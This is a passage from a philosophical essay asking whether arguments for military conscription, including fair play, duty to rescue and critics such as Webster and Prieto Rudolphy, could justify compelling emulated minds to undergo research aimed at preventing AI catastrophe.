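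The philosopher Robert Fullinwider thinks that people make too much of the student deferments. In a debate about conscription in *Philosophy & Public Policy Quarterly* (2003), he notes that nearly 27 million American men came of draft age during the war and 16 million of them never served. Four million escaped because they had high lottery numbers, eight times as many as received student deferments. In his view, the draft was discredited because it took so few of the available men that service looked like "a booby-prize for the unlucky few." A perfectly random draw would not have answered that complaint, because equal chances can still leave a few people carrying the whole burden.

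A lottery for emulated subjects could easily avoid the trouble with the capsules, but deciding who belonged in the draw would be harder. If it included only existing emulations, every biological person would in effect have a permanent deferment. A defender of this rule might compare biological people to men who failed the army's medical examination, since a person who has never been scanned has no emulation to experiment on. But the government could make more people eligible by scanning them, which with present methods would destroy their brains. If the government thought scanning was too much to demand of biological citizens, it would have to explain why it could demand something comparable of emulated ones.

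### Volunteers and universal service

Some supporters of conscription believe that volunteer armies are unfair. A recent version of their argument is that a small part of American society has done nearly all the country's fighting since the attacks of September 2001, and carries the guilt as well as the danger. Even in a justified war, soldiers may have to do things that weigh on their consciences for life. The citizens in whose name they fight are spared this burden, which mandatory national service would spread more widely.

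William Galston, who argues for conscription in the same debate, reports that only one of the first twenty-eight American soldiers to die in Iraq came from a well-off family. More than 70 percent of young adults supported the war, and about as many said they would refuse to take part. Galston would require eighteen months of military or civilian service from everyone able to perform it, with a lottery if the government could not afford to take them all.

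Galston also answers people who would rather pay taxes than serve. During the Civil War, a drafted man could buy his way out for $300, which the poor could not afford. Galston sees little moral difference between that system and one in which the well-off never need to enlist. He adds that nobody would want juries made up only of people who had signed up for the pay.

In *Why Civil and Military Conscription Deserve a Second Look*, Altenburger likewise argues that universal service would share the burdens of defense and public services more fairly than current institutions do. He thinks this argument holds even if citizens have no duty to defend their country.

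Fullinwider accepts that a society may compel people to defend it when it has to. But he argues that American volunteers were already defending the country, so compulsion would add nothing, and that most of Galston's conscripts would do civilian work such as tutoring children. This seems right, because the fair-play principle is about how to divide a burden that people must bear, and a state that can fill its army with willing recruits has not shown that it needs to force anyone. There is also an economic case for volunteers. Still, Fullinwider's reply does little to address the situation of recruits who enlisted because they had no better prospects.

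The argument about guilt is harder to assess. If a war is wrong, drafting more people makes more people take part in the wrong. If it is justified, spreading the guilt might be fair, but the draft would also impose it on people who had not chosen to risk it. Either way, the argument would not support conscripting emulated subjects, because a research subject suffers harm and does not inflict it. The guilt would fall on the researchers and on the public that wanted the research.

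### Whether a fair share can include one's own death

People usually think of a fair share as proportional to the benefit a person receives. It is hard to see how a person's death could be proportional to any benefit, since he would not be alive to enjoy it.

Klosko responds by comparing burdens and benefits for the community as a whole, and so for its typical member. He does not require that each person benefit on balance. He holds that an army may sacrifice some of its soldiers if the mission is important enough and it chooses them fairly, and that those soldiers still have an obligation to go.

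Suppose that an invasion would kill one person in five, and that a country can prevent it by drafting one person in ten, half of whom will die. Before anyone is chosen, the draft lowers everyone's risk of death from 20 percent to 5 percent, so everyone has reason to want it. Once chosen, the draftees face a risk of 50 percent, which is higher than the 20 percent they would have faced if the country had not defended itself.

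Those draftees cannot owe their service in return for protection, because on balance the scheme has made them less safe. The best reply to them is the contract theorist's, which judges the scheme by each person's prospects before the draw. At high levels of risk, therefore, the fair-play argument depends on the contract argument.

Klosko does set a limit, which is that "hopeless causes require volunteers." He argues that when resistance is likely to fail and get everyone killed, a citizen who disagrees with the decision to fight has no obligation to join in. He applies this to Melos, a small Greek island whose people, as Thucydides describes, chose to resist an overwhelming Athenian force. He says the same of the Alamo, the Texas fort whose defenders died fighting a much larger Mexican army in 1836. Their commander had offered to let anyone leave.

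Klosko also considers a case very close to compulsory research participation. Scientists could learn an enormous amount by experimenting on unwilling people, and everyone might benefit from the results. Klosko doubts that the benefits would justify the terrible harm in ordinary times. But if a plague threatened to kill a large part of the community and such experiments could probably avert it, he writes that "perhaps" they should go ahead, and individuals would have an obligation to comply. He compares such institutions to those in Shirley Jackson's story "The Lottery," in which villagers draw lots and stone the loser to death. The comparison suggests that he is uneasy about the conclusion, but it does seem to follow from his conditions.

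Unlike people facing a possible AI catastrophe, the community in Klosko's example already faces the plague and has good reason to expect the experiments to work. He also requires that a scheme's benefits obviously outweigh its burdens. Research on emulations does not yet meet that requirement, because it may come too late to help and some critics expect it to make AI more dangerous. On present evidence, the research looks more like the Alamo than like the plague example, so by Klosko's standard it would have to rely on volunteers. If it became clear that the experiments would probably prevent a catastrophe, his principle could support drafting subjects, provided that the people who stood to be saved shared the risk of selection.

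## The view that military service enforces a duty to rescue others

If military service depends on an agreement or on benefits received, someone who never agreed and received little may not owe it. A third justification avoids this problem by appealing to the duty to rescue. Most people accept that we must save others from grave harm when the sacrifice is not too great. A man who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning must wade in, even if he ruins his clothes and gets to work late. He owes this to the child whether or not they share a country. An invasion puts many people in the child's position, so a state that drafts its citizens may only be making them do what they already ought to do.

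Of the three justifications, this one would most easily cover emulations, since it does not depend on their history. But the duty to rescue requires only limited sacrifice, and a person risks far more by fighting a war than by wading into a pond to save someone.

### Fabre on duties to protect

Fabre, a political philosopher at Oxford, argues in *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism* that fighting a just war is often a way of rescuing other people by force. An army that stops a massacre abroad is a clear example. National defense is a less obvious one, since states usually say they are fighting for territory and self-government. Fabre replies that territory and self-government matter because of what they do for individual people's lives, and that real invaders almost always threaten to kill anyone who resists. She thinks that if an invader threatened nobody's life, even after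 taking over, the victims would have no just cause for war. Soldiers who resist an ordinary invasion are therefore protecting one another and civilians, as well as themselves.

Fabre mentions three reasons why a person might owe this protection to his fellow citizens. Citizenship might create special duties, soldiers in wars of national defense might really be fighting for their loved ones, or people might owe protection to anyone at risk of severe harm. She doesn't choose among them, and concludes only that each of us sometimes has a duty to kill in defense of others.

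She does not discuss emulations, but whether they had this duty would depend on where it comes from. If it comes from citizenship, an emulation would have to be a citizen first. If it comes from love, an emulation that remembered the scanned person's family might well have it. If people owe protection to anyone in danger, an emulation would only need to be able to help without unreasonable sacrifice. But that last reason would also give a Canadian the same basic duty to protect Ukrainians that Ukrainians have to protect one another, which is a broader duty than most governments would like.

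The duty can also begin before anyone is in danger. In an example Fabre develops from work by the philosopher Chiara Cordelli, a man who cannot swim has no duty to jump into a deep pond after a child. But if he could have foreseen the situation and easily learned to swim, he did wrong by not learning. Fabre concludes that countries may have a duty to maintain an army before they need one. Similar reasoning could support research on emulations before an AI catastrophe begins.

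However, Fabre limits this duty in two ways. People do not have to prepare if doing so would burden them excessively, and they may not prepare by imposing burdens on third parties that those parties could not reasonably be expected to bear. The need for research therefore would not by itself give a government the right to use emulated subjects. The government would first have to show that the subjects ought to accept the harm. Fabre also thinks that people should bear heavier burdens to repair a danger they wrongfully caused. By that standard, companies that recklessly built dangerous AI would owe more than an emulation that had nothing to do with it.

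Fabre herself doubts that the duty to protect extends to compulsory combat. The philosopher Ned Dobos argues that military training injures soldiers morally by removing their horror of killing. In reply, Fabre agrees that people cannot reasonably expect one another to bear this injury, and concedes that it counts against conscripting unwilling recruits into combat units. Her argument might still support taxing people to pay for an army, or perhaps drafting them for noncombat jobs such as driving trucks.

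A research subject would not have to kill anyone, so this concession does not directly protect emulations. But an experiment that edited a subject's mind might damage the same moral reactions, and then Fabre's reason for exempting the unwilling soldier would apply to the subject too.

### Ukraine's draft and its closed border

Enforcing a duty to protect can involve barring people from leaving the country, as Ukraine did with men eligible for conscription on the first day of the Russian invasion in February 2022. Western intelligence agencies expected a quick Russian victory, and almost 20 percent of the population fled abroad in the first few weeks, according to *No escaping Ukraine?* (Nili 2025). By April 2, Ukraine had regained control of Kyiv and the area around it.

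Ukraine's draft and travel ban remain in force. iPress' *Рада продовжила воєнний стан та мобілізацію до 29 січня 2027 року* reports that in October 2026 parliament extended martial law and mobilization for the 21st time, until January 29, 2027. Men aged 50 to 60 are still banned from leaving except on grounds defined by law, according to 24 Канал's *Виїзд за кордон та мобілізація чоловіків 50* (2026). The rules are looser for some men below draft age. *Выезд за границу для мужчин до 24 лет* (Позняковская, 2026) describes a petition to extend the right of temporary departure to men of 23 and 24, whom the government keeps in the country although they are too young to be drafted.

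Enforcing Ukraine's draft takes a lot of work. Between January and August 2026, draft offices sent the police more than 1.5 million requests to find men liable for service, though some men may be the subject of more than one, according to УНН's *Сколько уклонистов разыскивают по обращениям ТЦК* (2026). The government has also tried to make service more bearable. The Irish Times' *Ukraine’s army reforms aim to tackle chronic manpower shortage and exhaustion* (2026) reports that new fixed-term contracts guarantee soldiers six months away from duty when they finish, which officials hope will slow desertion.

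The government also plans to cut exemptions. Employees of businesses it classes as critical can avoid the draft, but tens of thousands of firms could lose that status, according to NV's *Tens of thousands of Ukrainian businesses could lose critical status* (2026). Zoria (2026) reports in *Thousands of Ukrainian workers to lose deferments* that Kyiv is calling for "soft coercion" into the army. Shakhova (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s plan to tighten military exemptions draws fire from lawmakers, businesses* that 63 lawmakers asked the government in October to reverse its changes to the exemptions and consult businesses.

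Ukrainian women may volunteer but do not have to serve, and only those with medical or pharmaceutical training must register. Hodunova (2026) reports in *Can women solve Ukraine's manpower problem?* that more than 75,000 women work in the armed forces, about 55,000 of them as military personnel. In August, former defense minister Oleksii Reznikov said service should be mandatory for both sexes, which would double the number of people available. After an American envoy said something similar, parliament replied that it was not even considering the idea.

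These rules only partly fit a duty to rescue. Such a duty depends on what a person can do and how much of a burden it would be, so a healthy woman who could fly a drone would seem to owe as much as a man who could. The exemption for critical workers is easier to defend, because an electrician may protect more people by keeping the power on than by joining the infantry.

### Whether other countries could have closed their borders

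Nili, a political theorist at Northwestern University, asks whether Ukraine's neighbors could also have turned back people able to fight, to sustain the resistance. He calls this external conscription, and argues that there is no basic moral difference between it and internal conscription, in which a country drafts its own citizens and bars them from leaving.

He assumes, without trying to prove it, that fair play gives citizens a duty to fight when a defensive war is just. He also holds that this duty does not depend on a government's order. On his view, if Russia had removed Ukraine's government in the first days of the invasion, Ukrainians would still have had a duty to fight as long as they had a reasonable chance of success.

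Turning people back is easiest to justify when the invaded country already has a draft. Nili compares a neighbor that turns back draft evaders to one that refuses entry to people charged with tax evasion. It is harder to justify in the first confused days of a war, when foreign governments may have to act without a draft law to enforce. Even then, he would allow exemptions for pacifists and others with special claims. He also excludes people whom another country has already admitted permanently, since admitting them implies a promise not to uproot them. That would rule out some of the pressure on Ukrainians abroad that Raymond describes as increasingly coercive repatriation in *Ukraine is conscripting its citizens abroad. Is that strictly legal?*

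One objection is that foreign governments have no authority to make Ukrainians fight. Nili answers that threats to basic interests such as survival concern everyone, and that every emergency is such a threat. If the local government cannot or will not respond adequately, any government able to enforce people's duties may do so. He admits that he cannot fully defend this broad claim, but supports it with examples.

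In Nili's main example, you are on a train to the airport, sitting behind a physician who is talking on the phone in a rare language that you happen to speak. You learn that he has embarrassing financial troubles and will probably lose a desperately needed loan if he misses his flight. Then the staff call for a doctor to save a passenger's life, and he ignores them. Nili thinks it is permissible for you to threaten to reveal his secrets unless he helps, even though you are a stranger and he will probably lose the loan by helping.

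That seems right, but the physician stands to lose only money. Suppose instead that the passenger has an infection that kills one in ten of the doctors who treat it. It is much less clear that the physician must help, or that a stranger may threaten him if he won't. Nili stipulates that the burden must not be heavy enough to cancel the duty, so we can't use his example to judge whether a serious risk of death would cancel it. He also points out that military service is equally burdensome whichever government enforces it. This is a good reply to someone who accepts the draft and objects only to foreign enforcement, but not to someone who thinks the burden is too great for any government to impose. Nili allows that readers alarmed by his conclusion might do best to reject both forms of conscription.

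His principle does not let everyone enforce everyone else's duties. By default, outsiders should leave the response to a functioning, reasonably well-ordered state. If that state chooses a limited draft, or none, foreigners should be reluctant to overrule it. Applied to emulations, this default would count against a laboratory that compelled subjects on its own authority. But it holds only when the state is willing and able to respond adequately, and a laboratory convinced that its government was ignoring the danger from AI would probably claim that this condition was not met.

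Another objection is that if everyone shares responsibility for the emergency, it is unfair to make Ukrainians do the fighting. Nili answers that foreigners can often replace doctors who emigrate from poor countries, but there is no time to replace people who leave at the start of an invasion. If another hundred thousand people able to fight had left Kyiv as the Russians approached, the same number of foreign volunteers might have arrived too late. Departures also discourage those who stay, since each person's willingness to fight depends partly on whether they expect others to fight.

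An equivalent reason for singling out emulations is hard to find. They might be the only possible subjects for some experiments, just as the physician may be the only doctor on the train, but the government might be able to restrict AI companies instead.

Nili is also willing to grant that a country loses the authority to push others into a war if it refuses to bear its fair share of the burden. His example is Germany, which at first sent Ukraine helmets when it should have been sending tanks and ammunition. A country that compelled emulations to undergo dangerous experiments but wouldn't slow its own AI companies would have a similar problem. Nili does not think a country loses the authority to act now merely because it is unsure whether it will provide support later. For example, you may make the physician help even if you are unsure whether you will have the willpower to get off at the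 next stop and translate for him.

Finally, Nili accepts that a country may draft its citizens to defend foreigners. He thinks the United States could have conscripted soldiers against the Axis powers even if it had faced no threat itself. But he would forbid this if sending weapons or money would work just as well, or if a clear majority of citizens opposed it. He also requires any draft to leave people a real choice to refuse, which could be hard to guarantee for an emulation.

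### Why war might demand more than ordinary rescue

We admire a passer-by who runs into a burning building at a one-in-ten risk of death, but few people think he must do it, and we don't punish him for refusing. Anyone who defends conscription as enforced rescue has to explain why a soldier must accept a risk like that. Neither Fabre nor Nili fully explains this, but several explanations are available.

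The most obvious is the number of people saved. Suppose that an army of 500,000 conscripts saves two million people and loses 50,000 of its own soldiers. Each conscript runs a 10 percent risk of death, and the army saves four people for every conscript who serves. A person should arguably risk more to save four people than to save one. But the average overstates how many lives depend on any one conscript, because the army would probably have done almost as well without him. It is also unclear whether saving four people is enough to make a 10 percent risk of death compulsory, since most of us would still consider it heroic, rather than a duty, to enter the burning building if four people were inside.

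If one subject's participation had a one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people from extinction, it would save 8,000 lives on average, which might be enough to require a great sacrifice. But nobody knows how to estimate that chance for a particular experiment, and if a guess were accepted, researchers could use the same calculation to justify doing almost anything to a subject. The calculation would also apply to biological people whenever experiments on them had a similar chance of helping.

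A second explanation is that reciprocity might oblige people to attempt risky rescues for one another that they would not owe a stranger. In a fishing village, everyone might agree to take turns in the lifeboat, and each family would be safer because the others had promised to go out in a storm. Rough seas would hardly excuse a villager from taking his turn. But this explanation relies on the fair-play and contract arguments, so it shares their limits. A village that would never launch the boat for a newcomer could not demand that he row. Similarly, a community that would not protect emulations from harm could not use reciprocity to demand that they protect it.

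Reciprocity is also hard to reconcile with the claim that every emergency concerns all of humanity. If Ukrainians must risk death because they protect one another, that may explain why Ukraine can draft them, but it doesn't clearly give Poland a right to send back those who have fled there.

The remaining explanation is that people defend a country together. If a swimmer is drowning too far out for anyone on the beach to reach alone, but twenty people could form a chain and pull her in, each ought to join as long as enough others will. Nobody can excuse himself by saying he could not have saved her alone. This is a good answer to the soldier who says that one man makes no difference. It also suggests why compulsion might help, since people are more willing to join a chain when they know the others will hold on.

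But acting together does not by itself oblige anyone to accept a greater risk. If the person at the far end of the chain had a one-in-three chance of drowning, the others could not insist that he go there just because they were all taking part. They could draw lots, and he might then have to accept the result, but largely because the draw was fair. An experiment on one emulated subject may not need other subjects to take part. If its results are useful without them, the subject lacks the reason that people on the beach have for joining the chain.

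Together, these explanations can justify asking more of a citizen in a war than of a passer-by at a pond. They are most convincing when many lives are at stake, everyone shares the risk, and the plan is likely to work. They do not establish a general duty to accept a high risk of death, and give even less support to a duty to accept severe suffering for research that may fail.

A defender of conscription could drop the claim that people have such a duty and argue that the state may impose the risk anyway. Steinhoff, criticizing an argument by the philosopher Kieran Oberman, describes a bomber pilot whose attack on a military target will kill innocent bystanders. The attack may be justified if the mission is important enough, but the bystanders have no duty to let themselves be killed and may defend themselves. If conscription works the same way, the state may compel a soldier or an emulated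 subject to serve, but they do no wrong by escaping, much as Hobbes held about soldiers.

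## The view that no state may compel people to fight

Critics of conscription deny that a state is entitled to draft people. That claim might be false even if conscripts may rightly run away. Some critics object to the compulsion itself, while others argue that the usual justifications of war and government cannot justify conscription, or that conscription endangers a conscript's conscience as well as his life. Few of these arguments would rule out every possible draft, and not all of them would rule out compelling an emulated person.

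### Conscription as involuntary servitude

An old complaint about the draft is that it turns a free person into government property. Daniel Webster (1814) raised it in Congress in *Speech on the Draft*, two years into the United States' war with Britain. The army was short of men, and James Monroe, the secretary of war, wanted to draft one man in twenty-five. Webster called the constitutional argument for this an attempt "to extract slavery from the substance of a free government." He warned that the government was claiming a power to take men in peace as well as war, keep them for life and send them wherever it liked.

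Webster's best argument was an analogy with borrowing. Monroe had reasoned that Congress's power to raise armies would be useless if too few people enlisted, so it must include a power to compel them. Webster replied that Congress also has the power to borrow, so if nobody would lend, the same reasoning would let it seize people's savings and give them certificates in exchange. He thought a forced loan far less outrageous than forced service. He added that if a government may claim any power it might need, and decides for itself what it needs, then it can have whatever powers it chooses.

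But Webster accepted some compulsion. He accepted that the government could call out the state militias to repel an invasion, and militia service was partly compulsory. He opposed conscription for an army that could invade Canada. If a conscript died in such an invasion, he said, "in the sight of Heaven it is murder." He still allowed that the safety of the country and its liberties "may demand the sacrifice" of a citizen's life.

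Monroe's plan never became law, and the first national draft came in 1863, during the Civil War. Two years later the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery and "involuntary servitude". Several men who had refused to register for the First World War draft cited the amendment against it in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Selective Draft Law Cases* (1918; *Arver* and five other appeals).

The Court dismissed the men's claim of involuntary servitude in one sentence. It could not conceive how making them perform a "supreme and noble duty" could be such servitude, and it called the claim "refuted by its mere statement." This reasoning assumes that the men had the duty, which they denied.

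Elsewhere in the opinion, the Court argues that a power to raise armies that depends on each citizen's consent is not really a power. But as Webster's comparison shows, the power to borrow is still a power even though it depends on willing lenders. The Court also argues that a just government's duty to the citizen implies his duty to serve. It cites Vattel, an eighteenth-century writer on the law of nations, and then says that so many countries had a draft that it need not argue further. A footnote lists 33 of them, including Germany, then at war with the United States. The Court declines to consider the opposition of 1814, saying it has already disposed of the claim that compulsory service is incompatible with free government.

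The government's brief made a better argument. The words "involuntary servitude" also appear in a 1787 ordinance for the Northwest Territory, where the law required men to serve in the militia, so the people who used the phrase apparently did not think it covered military service. That is decent evidence of what the amendment meant, but it does not show that compulsory service was morally acceptable in 1787 or later.

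Waxman (2022), in *Remembering the Selective Draft Law Cases*, calls the opinion "rambling" and "barely-coherent", and attributes the Court's confidence partly to the timing of the decision. American troops were already fighting in Europe and hundreds of thousands more were about to follow, so striking down the draft would have been disastrous. When a defense lawyer suggested that the public had not approved the war, the Chief Justice rebuked him for making "a very unpatriotic statement."

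*American Constitutionalism*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reports that most state courts upheld the draft during the Civil War. Pennsylvania's supreme court first ruled against it by a narrow majority, and reversed itself only after a new judge replaced one of that majority, as Waxman describes. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1918 opinion cites the Pennsylvania case as support without mentioning the reversal. In 1968 Justice William O. Douglas pointed out, in a dissent reproduced by FindLaw, that the Court had never decided whether the government could draft men without a declaration of war, as it was then doing for Vietnam.

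The decision is therefore good evidence of what American law allows but poor evidence that conscription is justified. A better reply to the charge of servitude comes from a critic of the draft, the legal philosopher Marcela Prieto Rudolphy, who argues in *War and Coercion* (2024) that coercion cannot be what is wrong with conscription, because then nearly everything a state does would be suspect. Whether coercion is justified depends on what people must do and who makes them do it. Conscripts also usually differ from slaves in that their service ends and nobody may sell them.

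This reply does not answer the version of the objection that the philosopher A. John Simmons gives in *The Obligations of Citizens and the Justification of Conscription* (2000). Governments often coerce people because they have done something wrong, or to stop them from doing it, but Simmons points out that a government conscripts a man because he was born in its territory and still lives there. He also argues that the draft is not justified by being efficient or sharing burdens fairly, as its defenders often claim, just as an executive may not force people to work in his factory no matter how scrupulously he chooses them.

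Taxes also fall on people who have done nothing wrong, so this contrast alone does not show that conscription is worse than taxation. It shows that a state must first justify demanding the service at all, even if the lottery is fair. The same would be true of a lottery for emulated subjects. The comparison with slavery would also be closer for them, because somebody would presumably own the computer they ran on, and their service could last as long as the project did. A law could set a term and forbid their sale, but no such law exists yet because nobody has needed one.

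### Ryan's conscription paradox

Many people think that a country may fight an invader because its citizens have a right to defend themselves. In *Self-Defense and the Obligations to Kill and to Die* (2004), a response to David Rodin's book *War and Self-Defense*, the philosopher Cheyney Ryan asks how a state whose right to make war comes from that right can draft those same citizens and order them to die. He calls this the conscription paradox.

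Ryan says liberal thinkers who start from the individual have acknowledged the problem without solving it. Hobbes avoided it by letting most subjects refuse to fight. F. H. Bradley, a British philosopher who thought our duties come from our place in a community, wrote that social contract theories could explain the state's right to compel self-sacrifice only by "the most palpable fictions."

Suppose a gang attacks two neighbors. Each may fight back, run away or surrender. If they form an alliance, they may defend each other, but it is hard to see how combining their rights would allow one of them to force the other toward the gang at gunpoint. An alliance of forty million people has more to lose, but each member has the same rights as each neighbor.

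A defender of conscription might reply that people may also defend others, so a conscript can die in a justified defense even though he does not save himself. This removes the contradiction, but permission to help someone does not include permission to make a third person help. To justify that compulsion, the state would have to rely on the duty to rescue or on the contract theorist's case for a draft, both of which have limits.

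One can also reject Ryan's starting point. Perhaps a state fights to protect something that belongs to the whole community, such as its independence, and the right of individual self-defense has little to do with it. That would make conscription easier to explain. But people who take this view must accept that a community's interests can outweigh a member's claim to his own life, a conclusion many liberals hoped to avoid by starting from self-defense.

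The paradox therefore shows only that the right of self-defense is not enough to justify conscription, not that conscription is wrong. It does not arise for a volunteer army. A government that defended research on emulations by appealing to humanity's right to protect itself would face the same problem. That right would support using force against whoever was creating the danger, such as a company that refused to shut down a dangerous system, but not against an emulated subject, who, like a conscript, has attacked nobody.

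### Prieto Rudolphy on duties to one's own state

International law lets a state draft its own citizens but makes it a war crime to draft captured enemies. Prieto Rudolphy asks whether citizens owe their state a special duty to fight that could explain the difference.

She first distinguishes the duty to fight from political obligation, which none of its defenders considers absolute. A theory of political obligation might therefore give us good reason to pay parking fines but still be too weak to require us to kill and die.

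She then considers the main theories, which include consent, fair play, and the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that belonging to a political society can be valuable in itself and that members should do their share to sustain it as its norms require. Jeremy Waldron, like Rawls, holds that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions. Other writers argue that people should obey a law because it was made democratically, but that argument could at most justify conscription in democracies.

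Prieto Rudolphy argues that most of these theories, if they worked, would bind people to other communities too. If we owe service in return for benefits, foreigners who benefit also owe it, and defeating an aggressor benefits many other countries by making them safer. If we must support just institutions, we must support those abroad as well as those at home. A Norwegian might then owe service to Ukraine, and members of a just community that is not a state might owe service to that community. The theories would give everyone a duty to fight in just wars, whereas defenders of conscription usually have in mind a duty to one's own state.

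Under these theories, she argues, many citizens in practice have no obligation even to their own state, because philosophers designed the theories for reasonably just societies. Real states neglect some of their people and oppress others. She cites Raff Donelson's argument that Black Americans and the police are in something like Hobbes's state of nature, since the state does not provide even basic personal security between them. People who benefit least from the state are often the most likely to be drafted, and fairness can hardly require them to risk their lives in return for benefits they never received.

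She accepts that some people have a duty to fight, either because they have gained a great deal from their state or because they agreed to serve by joining the army. But governments cannot tell who these people are, so a general draft will also force many people to fight who have no duty to do so. She thinks this is reason enough for international law to ban conscription.

Defenders of conscription could accept that the duty to fight crosses borders, as Fabre and Nili are willing to do, and explain national drafts as a division of labor. Everyone may have some duty to help poor children, but it makes sense for each government to tax its own residents to do so, because it knows who they are and can collect the money. Similarly, Ukraine's government may be the right one to call up Ukrainians, even if people elsewhere also ought to help.

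The point about unjust states weakens the fair-play principle more than the duty to rescue. A man whom the government has always neglected may owe it nothing, but if an invading army is about to kill his neighbors, he may still owe them his help. He would owe this to them and not to the state, but that matters little, since governments routinely make parents pay the support they owe their children. Prieto Rudolphy allows that a state could "perhaps" enforce duties that citizens owe one another. The older difficulty remains that rescuers do not have to accept every risk.

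A ban on conscription might also help aggressors, who would go on drafting while law-abiding countries stopped. Prieto Rudolphy thinks this worry is overblown, since a country under attack could still hire professional soldiers and appeal for volunteers. But Ukraine already has professional soldiers and volunteers, and it still relies on the police to find men who are avoiding the draft. A country in its position might lose a just war if it followed her rule.

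### The danger to a conscript's conscience

A soldier may have to kill people he has no right to kill. In *Filling the Ranks*, Parry and Easton (2023) argue that we owe it to people not to expose them to moral risk, the risk of doing something seriously wrong. They write about how Britain recruits young volunteers, especially in poor areas, but they also describe coercion as a way of imposing moral risk, and a draft is an obvious example.

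To separate moral risk from ordinary danger, they imagine an army whose soldiers operate drones and robots in complete safety and take a harmless drug that prevents trauma. They think recruiting disadvantaged young people for this work would still be objectionable in some way. The soldiers would be much more likely than a fishing crew to kill someone wrongly, even though the crew's work may be more dangerous.

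Parry and Easton argue that if someone else put a wrongful killer in that position, the killer has been wronged as well as the victims. In their example, you wake up with a hazy memory of the night before. You know that there was an assault, and that you were either the attacker or the victim. They expect that, at least for some injuries, you would strongly prefer to learn that you were the victim. If so, doing wrong is bad for the wrongdoer, apart from any guilt or punishment. They add that pushing someone toward wrongdoing disrespects his ability to recognize what is right and act on it.

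An excuse does not remove the problem. If a government lies to its conscripts about why they are fighting, they may be blameless, but they have still killed innocent people, and they would have had good reason to want someone to stop them. Prieto Rudolphy applies the argument to conscription. Even lawful wars kill civilians, and armies often fight them unjustly, so she thinks a state that must not expose people to moral risk can hardly demand that they fight.

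Some just war theorists, including Walzer, would reply that soldiers do nothing wrong by fighting in an unjust war as long as they follow the rules of combat. Parry and Easton disagree, but their argument does not depend on Walzer being wrong. Almost any military operation carries a significant risk of breaking those rules, for example by causing disproportionate harm. Many thoughtful people also believe that taking part in an unjust war is wrong, so even someone who disagrees should admit that they might be right and that taking part is therefore a moral risk.

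The more serious difficulty is that staying at home can also be wrong. If a man ought to help defend his neighbors from a massacre, a draft may keep him from failing them. Parry and Easton call the claim against moral risk presumptive, meaning that strong enough reasons can override it. It therefore counts heavily against a draft for a dubious war, but less against one for a clearly defensive war, where the main worry is how the army fights.

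Governments can also lower the risk by giving people other work. The American draft law of 1917 did this for members of religious sects that opposed war, but not for men who had reached the same view on their own.

Relying on volunteers does not eliminate moral risk either. Supporters of national service complain that it leaves the risk to the people who enlist. In *Conscription as a Morally Preferable Form of Military Recruitment*, Mathias Sagdahl defends the Nordic model, a hybrid system he considers at least as justifiable as an all-volunteer force.

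Moral risk matters little for an emulated subject, who would harm nobody, but more for an emulated researcher. Some critics of brain modelling fear that its results could hasten dangerous AI. If they did, a government that had forced an emulated researcher to do this work would have made the researcher help cause the catastrophe.

### Europe's reasons for reviving the draft

The politicians now bringing conscription back to Europe mostly give more practical reasons. In *Is conscription morally justified today?* (2025), Luís Cordeiro-Rodrigues finds that they offer three main arguments: the draft prepares a country for war and deters attack, it honors the citizen's social contract with the state, and it teaches civic values and patriotism. He rejects all three, arguing that they may have been good reasons once, but warfare, conscription and society have since changed.

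The claim about readiness is the hardest to dismiss. Warfare has changed, but Russia and Ukraine both still draft men, and Ukraine is short of soldiers despite its drones. If a larger reserve would deter an invasion, a few months of training might be a small burden compared with the war it prevented. Latvia has more reason than Portugal to think a larger reserve would deter an invasion.

The claim about civic values is weaker. Ethik und Militär, a German journal of military ethics, questions whether commitment to the community has any self-evident link with military service. Prieto Rudolphy cites a study that found higher electoral turnout in countries with conscription, but argues that better citizenship is far too small a gain to justify making people kill and die. She also doubts that conscripts protect democracy, because Hitler, Stalin and Mussolini all had conscript armies, and conscripts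 in Chile, Argentina and Turkey did not prevent military takeovers.

A related argument, more common in the United States, is that leaders start wars too easily when their own families are safe. Ryan named this the "chickenhawk syndrome" in a later book. Prieto Rudolphy answers that a state should not violate some people's rights to reduce the number of wars, and that it could find other ways to make wars harder to start. She also suspects that conscription mostly helps governments fight unjust wars, because unjust wars are more common than just ones.

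### Which critics reject every draft

Some critics oppose all conscription. Jacobin's *Military Conscription Is a Crime Against Humanity* (2022) takes this position in its title and urges socialists to oppose the draft fiercely even in Britain and the United States, where it is unlikely to return. A pacifist who thinks all war is wrong would have to agree. If these critics are right, the first premise of the argument from precedent is false, even in an emergency, and compelling emulated people to serve would need a justification that does not rely on conscription.

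Most of the other critics allow exceptions. Webster would have accepted compulsion to repel an invasion. The economist Milton Friedman, who campaigned against the American draft, conceded that the case for compulsory service in a major war was strong. Cordeiro-Rodrigues objects to the reasons politicians give today, and Parry and Easton's claim against moral risk can be overridden.

Prieto Rudolphy wants a general legal ban on conscription, but she admits that there might be a moral exception when a state's existence is at stake and too few people volunteer. She would leave this exception out of the law because she thinks governments would abuse it.

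These critics reject drafts for unjust or unnecessary wars, but they do not rule out a narrower version of the first premise, that a state may compel people to risk death in a just cause when the state's survival depends on it and there are not enough volunteers. A defender of compulsory research could say that an AI catastrophe is such an emergency. But Webster's warning about a government that judges its own needs would be especially relevant, because everyone can see an invasion, whereas officials could announce an AI emergency while experts still disagreed about whether there was one. Officials could also declare that there were too few volunteers before they had asked any emulations to volunteer.

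## Whether a duty to fight implies a duty to be a research subject

Even if a state may draft soldiers when its survival is at stake, it may not be entitled to draft research subjects. Countries that conscript soldiers do not normally conscript people for drug trials, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids experiments on anyone "without his free consent," as *Surrogate consent to non-beneficial research* notes. Bioethicists have argued for decades about whether this difference makes sense. Their arguments concern biological people, so they apply to emulated subjects only by extension.

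### The duty to take part in research

The British bioethicist John Harris argued in 2005 that taking part in scientific research is a moral duty. *Free Riders and Pious Sons* (Chan and Harris, 2008) defends this claim with two arguments also used to support conscription. The first is that, in fairness, someone who willingly accepts the benefits of medicine should help sustain the research behind it. The second appeals to the duty to rescue, and Chan and Harris add that someone who could reasonably have prevented serious harm by taking part shares responsibility for that harm.

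The philosopher Iain Brassington objected that patients are not free riders, since they pay for medicine through taxes or insurance. Chan and Harris reply that a passenger who pays 50p for a £10 ride has not paid his share. They add that research needs people as well as money, and imagine a beach where everyone has paid for a lifeguard, who has wandered off. If a swimmer starts to drown, having paid does not excuse the others from helping.

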